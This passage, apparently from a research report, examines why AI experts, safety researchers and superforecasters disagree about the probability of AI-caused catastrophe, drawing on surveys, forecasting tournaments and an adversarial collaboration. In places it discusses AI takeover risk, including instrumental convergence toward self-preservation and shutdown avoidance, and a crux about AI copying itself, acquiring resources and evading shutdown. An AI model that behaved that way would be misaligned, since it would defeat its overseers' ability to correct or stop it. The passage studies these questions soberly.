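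Although the leaders gave high estimates, they didn't want to spend more on every AI risk. Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the 59 leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing AI systems from taking over by themselves. This doesn't mean they consider a takeover by AI less likely, since someone could think it is the largest risk but already gets enough of the available money.

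Another survey shows how much recruitment matters. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed answers from 421 people, most of whom had heard about the survey through the AI Digest newsletter or its posts on X. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. On a nearly identical question, 38% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least 10%. Most of the 421 said they had worked on or studied AI, so both samples consist largely of people in the field.

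### Subgroups of researchers

Differences between groups in the 2023 survey were small. Grace and colleagues found a median extinction estimate of 5% in both academia and industry. The median was 10% for researchers who took their first degree in Asia and 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe.

The regional difference is hard to interpret. On the question about the long-run effects of very powerful AI, the Asian group was slightly more optimistic than the North American one, with a median of 15% for extremely good outcomes compared with 10%. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both groups. People also favour round numbers, so a few changed answers can move a median from 5% to 10%.

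The survey's low response rate would bias its results if people who did not respond held different views. To check, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia.

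These imbalances probably had little effect on the median. Industry and academia had the same median, so more answers from industry would probably not have changed it much. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. More answers from Asia would, if anything, have raised the estimated risk.

Matching people on public information can't show whether worried researchers were more willing to take part than unworried ones with the same job and background. Grace thinks AI safety researchers probably were, but doubts there were enough of them to affect the results. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the median estimate among those who had thought about the subject little or not at all was still 5%. A few people also decline because they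 object to the survey. When Grace asked people who had declined the 2024 edition why, two of the 12 who replied said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

### What employers can and cannot explain

"Industry" in that survey covers every company whose researchers publish, so the equal medians are weak evidence about staff at the few companies that build the most advanced models. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes people from the AI industry and could in principle provide better evidence about them. But the institute's summaries of the panel's risk forecasts combine all the experts into one median, so readers can't tell whether economists worry less than people at AI companies.

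Anthropic has compared its own staff's views on AI capabilities and jobs with the public's, but it did not ask about catastrophe. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

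Experience may explain some of this. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three-quarters, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The jobs also differ, so both groups could be right about their own work.

Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar in both groups. The staff seem to expect more from AI than the public does, but to have a similar view of how it would affect the labour market. If they reason about catastrophe in the same way, they might give higher estimates than the public only because they expect powerful systems sooner. They might equally give lower estimates because they trust their employer's precautions.

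### Where experts and superforecasters part

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters' median. But in the 2025 biorisk study, biology specialists and generalist forecasters gave similar answers, whether or not they assumed new AI capabilities. On the 2026 panel's question about an AI-caused event with 50 deaths, the superforecasters' median was higher than the experts'. Any explanation of the gap has to account for why it appears for some outcomes and not others.

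The tournament's questions about disease offer some evidence, because the same people judged several outcomes. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports these medians for the period to 2100.

| Outcome | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters | Experts' median as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills more than 10% of humanity | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 |
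| Engineered pathogen kills more than 10% of humanity | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Natural pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 |
| Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |

The gap grows as the outcome has less precedent. Forecasters of natural epidemics could start from the historical record, though they disagreed about which centuries to count. There is no such record for an engineered pathogen that kills nearly everyone. The figures are tentative because only seven biorisk experts completed this final survey.

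The groups also disagreed about how likely an engineered epidemic that kills a tenth of humanity would be to go on to kill almost everyone. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives about one in three for the experts and about one in 80 for the superforecasters. On AI, the two groups roughly agreed on this step and disagreed about whether a catastrophe would happen at all.

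The medians were much closer on specific routes to an epidemic. By 2050, the experts expected 0.5 laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people, and the superforecasters expected 0.68. The experts expected 3.4 biological attacks on that scale, and the superforecasters expected two. For attacks that kill more than 100,000 people, the experts' medians were zero and the superforecasters' added up to about 0.19.

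The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for the worst outcome but lower estimates for attacks that would probably have to come first. Williams suggests that some participants may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates of particular routes. The experts may also have been thinking of a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself.

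### Selection, knowledge and influence

People who already fear a catastrophe may be more likely to choose a career preventing one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 biologists put the chance of some catastrophe at 20% and the other 900 put it at 1%. If 30% of the worried biologists and 1% of the others go to work on catastrophic risk, the new field will have 30 worried members and nine unworried ones. Before anyone learns anything new or changes their mind, the field's average estimate will be 15.6%, compared with 2.9% for all 1,000 biologists.

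The tournament's recruitment made this kind of selection likely. The organisers advertised for experts and approached academic departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts who started were graduate students, and Williams warns against treating the group as representative of the field. In a later project, the organisers looked for people who disagreed about AI risk. Hadshar reports that all the concerned participants were domain experts, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters.

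Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on short-range questions, where things often stay as they are. Someone strongly inclined to expect little change would do well on those questions and would also give extinction a very low probability. Whether or not that inclination is sound, it would widen the gap between the groups even if both knew the same things about AI and viruses.

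Specialists may also give higher estimates because they understand the danger better. If so, they should be more accurate than outsiders on checkable questions in their field, and outsiders who learn what the specialists know should move towards the specialists' estimates. The disease forecasts fit this explanation only loosely. The two groups gave similar estimates for laboratory accidents, although knowledge of laboratories and pathogens ought to help predict them. They differed widely on how deadly someone could make a virus. Such knowledge may matter more for that question, but nobody can check the answer.

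Safety leaders are much more worried than researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Those researchers also know a lot about AI, so technical knowledge alone can't explain the difference. Safety leaders may know more about specific ways AI systems could escape control.

Employers and communities could also shape what their members believe, or what they are willing to say. If so, people's estimates should move toward their colleagues' after they join a group, and anonymous answers should differ from public ones. At Anthropic, for example, influence is hard to separate from selection. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, which would attract applicants who share that fear. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) relays a Washington Post account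 of how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to lead the staff. These could strengthen or shape that fear after people join.

Employers can make their staff less worried as well as more worried. Employees who own shares in an AI company have a financial reason to believe that its products are safe, and a manager may not welcome alarming forecasts. If some companies raise their staff's estimates and others lower them, the industry's median could match academia's even if employers strongly affect individual estimates.

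Surveying each person only once can't separate these explanations. For example, three employees of an AI company might all answer 20%, even though one held that estimate before applying and the other two started at 2%. Of those two, one might have changed their answer after seeing what unreleased models could do, and the other because their colleagues seemed worried.

Researchers could survey people before and after they join to see how much of the gap existed from the start. They could also compare applicants who narrowly got a job with those who narrowly missed it, since the two groups would have begun with similar views. Neither method would distinguish learning from social pressure, because learning and social pressure both happen after a person joins. Following people who leave might help, because they keep what they learned but no longer have the same colleagues. A large drop in their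 estimates would point to social pressure, unless they had left because they already disagreed.

### Whose forecasts came true

If specialists know more about AI, their earlier forecasts about it should have been more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and four of these were about AI's performance in tests or competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to what actually happened.

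| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results surprised both the experts and the superforecasters, but each surprised the experts less. The results are far from independent, because language models improved faster than expected at almost everything. Treated as a single surprise, they support the experts' view of AI progress about three times as well as the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios would raise that factor to about 65, but this would be valid only if the results were independent.

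Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the climate questions. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by a factor of 60, and superforecasters by a factor of 32. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their better record on AI may come partly from general optimism about technology rather than special knowledge of AI.

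The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing one group over the other would have.

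The laboratory trial also gave a mixed result. Superforecasters best predicted the novices' success rates, while virologists best predicted how little difference AI would make. To choose the better forecasters, a government would have to know in advance which of these predictions it needed.

Forecasters have not consistently underestimated AI, either. Most of those who predicted the results of the laboratory trial expected too much from AI. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, most of them worried about AI, who made forecasts for 2025 around the start of that year. Their median forecasts were very close to the results on tests of machine learning research and advanced mathematics. They were too low on a test of hacking skill (62% against a result of 82%) and on the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies ($16 billion against $30.4 billion).

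The same people gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high during the year, and it did. OpenAI's rating concerns whether a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training, while the laboratory trial counted novices who finished the physical work. Forecasters can underestimate the chance of a higher rating and still overestimate the trial's result, so a good record on one is weak evidence of accuracy on the other. Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

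### From near-term questions to catastrophes

Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no relationship to their views of long-term risks. When the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the most accurate group did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than the least accurate. Short-range accuracy therefore gives officials no clear way to decide whose long-range estimates to believe.

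Forecasting skill could still be useful for judging catastrophes despite this result. A score from 38 questions, several of which depended on the same surprise, is a noisy measure of skill, and that noise can hide a real relationship. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.2. The participants were also similar in accuracy, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

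Ordinary scoring is a poor measure of how well people judge very small probabilities. If one forecaster gives an event a 3% chance, another gives it 0.38%, and it doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.0009 and 0.00001. If they then give 50% and 60% to something that does happen, their squared errors differ by 0.09, about 100 times as much. The ranking of forecasters will therefore depend almost entirely on questions like the second, even though the dispute over extinction is about probabilities like 3% and 0.38%.

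Skill at predicting test scores also differs from skill at judging how future AI systems would behave. More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, and some are more relevant to the dispute. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If it happens, the experts' forecast will again have been more accurate, but both groups could still be wrong about what such a system would do.

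## Whether familiarity with safety arguments explains concern

Some experts may worry less about AI because they have never come across the arguments for worrying. If so, they might disagree less if everyone read the same material. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned. But the link was weak, and concern may lead people to read about AI's dangers rather than result from it.

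### What the experts knew

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and estimates that about 10% responded. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers who answered came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study.

Participants rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety, on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

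| Safety concept | Meaning | Had at most heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably serve human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to evaluate and control AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to adopt certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
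| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is central to the fear of losing control of AI. An AI system told to run a factory and one told to prove theorems have different goals, but neither can achieve its goal if someone switches it off. Both would therefore have a reason to prevent that, even if nobody designed them to want to survive.

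Of the experts, 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well or well, another 16% knew it a little, and some of the remaining 63% had heard of it without knowing more. The paper's abstract is therefore wrong that only 21% had heard of it.

Participants also rated their familiarity with four machine learning concepts: machine learning algorithms in general, logistic regression, Markov random fields and empirical risk minimisation. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training data. Much of machine learning works this way, but 43% of the experts had at most heard of the term, so some of them probably use the method without knowing its name.

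Similarly, at least 14% of the experts accepted much of the idea of instrumental convergence while barely knowing the term. About 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 37% knew the term even a little.

### Tools and agents

Participants then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on common objections in 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts. The table gives six of them, slightly shortened, with the mean rating for each job.

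| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
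| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews. Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to agree with the first three statements, want AGI sooner and know less about safety research. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

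The evidence for two separate camps is weak. Answers to the statements were correlated, but so are height and weight, which don't divide people into two types. At least 20% of the experts must also have mixed the two worldviews, because 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. Holding both views is reasonable, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

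The ratings by job show more clearly what the experts dispute. Safety researchers' ratings were less than 0.4 points above those of academics and industry researchers on self-preservation drives, but at least 1.4 points below them on whether people can always turn AI off. Safety researchers seem to disagree with the other two groups more about whether people could stop AI than about whether it would try to survive.

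They were also much more doubtful that existing methods can produce AGI, which Field defines as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Someone with this doubt could fully understand instrumental convergence and still not be worried. AI has advanced a lot since the survey, so the doubt may now be less common.

### A weak correlation

Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.40 to −0.05 for the 111 participants. Familiarity therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation), though Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong.

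Even this weak relationship may depend on a few people. The percentages for each job are consistent with 86 answers in total, including eight from safety researchers, and the safety researchers' mean ratings are consistent with a group of only seven. If those seven rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else did, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the difference between them and the other experts would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity made no difference among academics and industry researchers. The survey may therefore mainly show that people who joined a safety fellowship know the terms and worry about AI.

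The result for turning AI off is a little harder to explain this way. Among participants who knew scalable oversight fairly well or well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The seven safety researchers' mean answer was 1.29, so none of them can have agreed. If all seven were in the first group, leaving them out would raise its 15% to a little over 20%, still well below 41%. But the group would then have fewer than 20 people, too few to be confident of the difference.

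Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" made less difference to whether participants expected future AI to be a tool without its own goals. Of those who knew it, 29% expected this, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

### Ignorance or selection

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from rejecting its premises. But the correlation between familiarity and concern would look the same if people who were already worried sought out the arguments, or chose jobs where everyone discusses them. Sceptics could also argue that the most concerned participants would worry less if they understood the technology better, since those participants knew slightly less about machine learning.

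Some sceptics clearly know the arguments. Kapoor and Narayanan have answered them at length, and the 2022 tournament's superforecasters kept their low estimates after months of discussion with experts. The forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* offers another explanation, arguing that most machine learning researchers have no confident theory of why AI will be safe, but assume that things will go well until overwhelming evidence shows otherwise. Someone who starts from that assumption could read all the safety literature and still ask for stronger evidence.

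In the much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 9% among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. This four-point gap is small compared with the 19-point interquartile range of answers to the general extinction question.

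The researchers caution that people may think about the subject because it already worries them. This is likely, since Grace explains that the answer "a great deal" meant the subject particularly interested the respondent. The answer "very little" meant the respondent couldn't remember thinking about it, so people evidently don't need to study the arguments to consider extinction possible.

The figures in another of the paper's tables, which appear to show a far larger effect, can't be right. The table reports that 71% of respondents who had thought more gave extremely bad long-run effects a chance above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. But the paper also gives a median of 5% for both groups on that question, and if 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must be above 10% too. The percentages would also leave only about 30 people with answers of 10% or more among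 the roughly 970 other respondents. The medians are more believable, and they show no difference between the groups.

### A few minutes of reading

An experiment can help separate ignorance from selection, because chance determines who encounters an argument. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts and asked them to rate the nine statements before and after reading it. The texts were an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies; a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and, for comparison, a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

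Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase was not statistically significant, and experts did not react clearly differently to the safety texts than to the news article. Field interprets this as a sign that the experts' worldviews are hard to change. The result fits poorly with the idea that sceptics are unconcerned because they haven't met the arguments, since reading them should then have changed some minds.

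The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects, though. Only 87 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If people's ratings before and after reading had a correlation of 0.8, the study could reliably detect only average changes of about half a point or more on the five-point scale. It is therefore fair evidence that a few minutes of reading won't close the 1.7-point gap between academics and safety researchers over whether the risks are overstated, but much weaker evidence about what months of study would do.

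Some participants read the texts, rejected their arguments, and explained why. One complained that the reading offered a dramatic story without evidence. Another objected to extending a trend line into the future, because by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length in physics.

A conversation may influence people more than a text because they can raise objections and hear a reply. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the alignment problem and the incentives that might lead AI systems to seek self-preservation. Shermohammed reports that, five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That figure doesn't measure how many became more worried, and people's accounts of what changed their minds are often unreliable.

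### An evening at Harvard

In a study of a public event at Harvard University in March 2026, newcomers to the subject changed their risk estimates the most. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then presented him with counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. They used Grace and colleagues' general question about extinction or disempowerment, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

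The audience was already very worried before the event, with a median answer of 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. Afterwards the median rose to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median rose so much because people chose from seven wide ranges of probability, and the median moved from the 40–60% range into the next one.

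| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One would expect this pattern if newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time. But people with unsettled opinions may move towards whatever they hear, and a talk on why AI is safe might have lowered their estimates just as much. No second audience heard such a talk for comparison. The people in the table also rated their own expertise, and the fall among the self-described experts came from just two of them.

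Familiarity did not predict how worried people were before the event, which conflicts with Field's result. Self-selection could explain this. People who knew little about AI risk may have come because they were worried, while people who knew more may have come because they enjoyed the debate. In that case, people more familiar with AI risk could be more worried in general, but not in this audience. By the end of the evening, the people who knew least gave the highest estimates.

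Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report more concern after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. They surveyed people only once after the talk, so nobody knows how many of the changes lasted. 40 other people answered only the first survey, and if the talk impressed them less, the results exaggerate its effect.

### Which capabilities people fear

None of Field's nine statements mentions biology, cyberattacks or persuasion, and the four safety concepts come mainly from research on keeping AI systems under human control. An expert on engineered viruses could therefore count as unfamiliar with AI safety. The survey provides some evidence about how much people fear losing control of AI, but almost none about whether they fear it more than other dangers.

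Learning about one danger can change how concerned an expert is without changing which danger they rank first. Suppose that reading about instrumental convergence triples someone's estimate for loss of control. If they started with 0.1% for loss of control and 2% for biological risks, biological risks would still come first, and the total would rise only from 2.1% to 2.3%. If they started with 1% for loss of control instead, it would move into first place, and the total would rise from 3% to 5%.

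Some of Field's participants had heard of rogue AI but were more concerned about other dangers. When asked about misconceptions, one said that catastrophe would come from slow damage to society, through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Another thought corporations using AI unethically were a more pressing risk than an evil AI system. Teaching these two participants the vocabulary of alignment might not change their priorities.

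Unfamiliarity with safety arguments could still affect how researchers across the profession rank risks. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most, and concludes that existential threats were not their main concern. An open question like this favours dangers that come to mind easily, and Saeri and colleagues suspect their own question about top concerns did the same. A researcher who has never heard an argument for loss of control is unlikely to name it. Grace and colleagues could use their existing data to test whether unfamiliarity matters, by checking whether people who had thought more about advanced AI rated the eleven scenarios of concern differently from people who had thought less about it.

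Familiarity with safety arguments may lead people to consider the same catastrophe scenarios, but it has not led them to rank those scenarios the same way. The safety and governance researchers surveyed in 2020 worked in organisations devoted to the subject, yet they disagreed widely about which of five scenarios was most likely.

A better experiment would randomly assign experts to read about loss of control, engineered viruses or the concentration of power, and ask all of them to rank the same dangers. If each group ranked the danger it had read about higher than the other groups did, what experts happen to have read would probably explain some of their disagreement.

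## Whether discussion and new evidence bring experts closer

Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion in the 2022 forecasting tournament did little to bring experts and superforecasters closer together. Long enough discussion should narrow the gap if people disagree mainly because they have heard different arguments. Some readers of the results blamed the quality of the debate. Participants had divided their attention between AI and many other questions, some teams had posted less as the months passed, and the strongest advocates of AI risk may not have taken part. The organisers therefore tried again with fewer people, a single subject and more support.

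### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second attempt, which ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Philip Eyrikson Tetlock's Wharton faculty page lists a 2025 version of the paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

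The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The organisers found the 11 concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and through a wider search for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. The organisers expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

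The sceptics read essays on AI risk and could question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

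| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but little of the change was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI policy was getting more attention. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. Not counting one who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group.

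The organisers had also, in effect, selected sceptics who had remained unpersuaded by the arguments in the tournament. The result is good evidence that firm disagreements can survive discussion, but weaker evidence about experts in general. The outcome is often unclear in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when researchers asked scholars whether an adversarial collaboration had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

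### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. They selected 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

A crux is useful only if the event is reasonably likely and would substantially change a person's risk estimate. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, gives an event a 35% chance and would raise their estimate to 28% if it happened. To be consistent, they must lower it to about 15.7% if it doesn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues compare the information a person expects to gain from such a question with the information that person would gain by learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The table gives some of the most informative questions,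 with medians calculated separately for each column.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Share of maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 2.4% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 1.5% |
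| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 1.4% |
| The same finding by evaluators | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.5% |

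Participants' own best questions were more informative than these group medians suggest. The median for each person's best question was 5.3% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics. The median person on each side would learn nothing about the risk by finding out whether the US economy had grown rapidly or whether a law required AI systems to be tested before release, although both are popular subjects of debate.

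Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median sceptic would ignore alignment researchers changing theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, rather than planning to follow those people.

Whether evaluators would find the abilities was the best question for bringing the two sides together. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example pair, the sceptic initially puts the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic would barely change their estimate. If they didn't, it would shrink to about 19. The sceptic gives the finding a 15% chance and the concerned participant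 31.5%, which the researchers combine into 22%. The average gap would then be 21.7 points, one point smaller than at the start. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

The reduction is so small partly because people with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction on average. As long as neither participant's estimate overtakes the other's, the expected gap in percentage points can therefore shrink only because the two disagree about how likely the event is. The average gap will still be 22.7 points if the concerned participant's forecast of 31.5% is right, and 20.9 if the sceptic's 15% is right. The 5% figure is good evidence that their forecasts for this event explain little of the dispute. If the event did happen, though, the median sceptic would raise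 their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. The concerned participants had often expected particular policies to make little difference, yet some lowered their estimates within weeks because of the attention policymakers were giving to AI. They also estimated the risk if AI killed people in two escalating incidents. Their median estimate was 37% when they had ten minutes to consider this and 17% when they had an hour.

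The wording of a crux can also be ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether "avoiding shutdown" meant renting space for backup copies from several cloud companies or breaking into secure computing centres, which would be much harder. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues have continued the search for better questions in *Conditional Trees*, for which they interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions.

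### Near agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or people's average rating of their own lives falling below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final estimates | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
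| Any of the severe harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of the severe harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

Widening the definition accounts for most of the fall in the ratio, but it increases the gap in percentage points. Extending the period reduces both the ratio and the gap. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a catastrophe and partly about how soon it would happen. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the median sceptic gave a 12% chance of severe harm in the following century and 20% in the eight centuries after that.

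The two groups still disagreed widely about AI disasters that might leave survivors. The concerned group's median probability for one that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32%, while the sceptics' was 1%. But sceptics gave human misuse of AI a 4% chance of causing a large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure.

The two groups also ranked the routes to extinction differently. The concerned group's median estimates were 12% for AI that intends to cause extinction, 3% for AI that causes it unintentionally and 0.5% for human misuse. The sceptics' medians for the same three routes were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%, so they ranked misuse as the most likely route. The two groups might therefore want to test different capabilities even if they agreed on the total risk.

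Sceptics and concerned participants gave almost the same odds that AI would become powerful by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

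The agreement over a thousand years is weaker than the medians suggest. At least three-quarters of the concerned participants gave severe harm a higher chance than the median sceptic's 30%. Nobody has shown that people can forecast so far ahead, and two people who have very little idea what the year 3000 will be like could easily give similar numbers.

### Where the burden of proof lies

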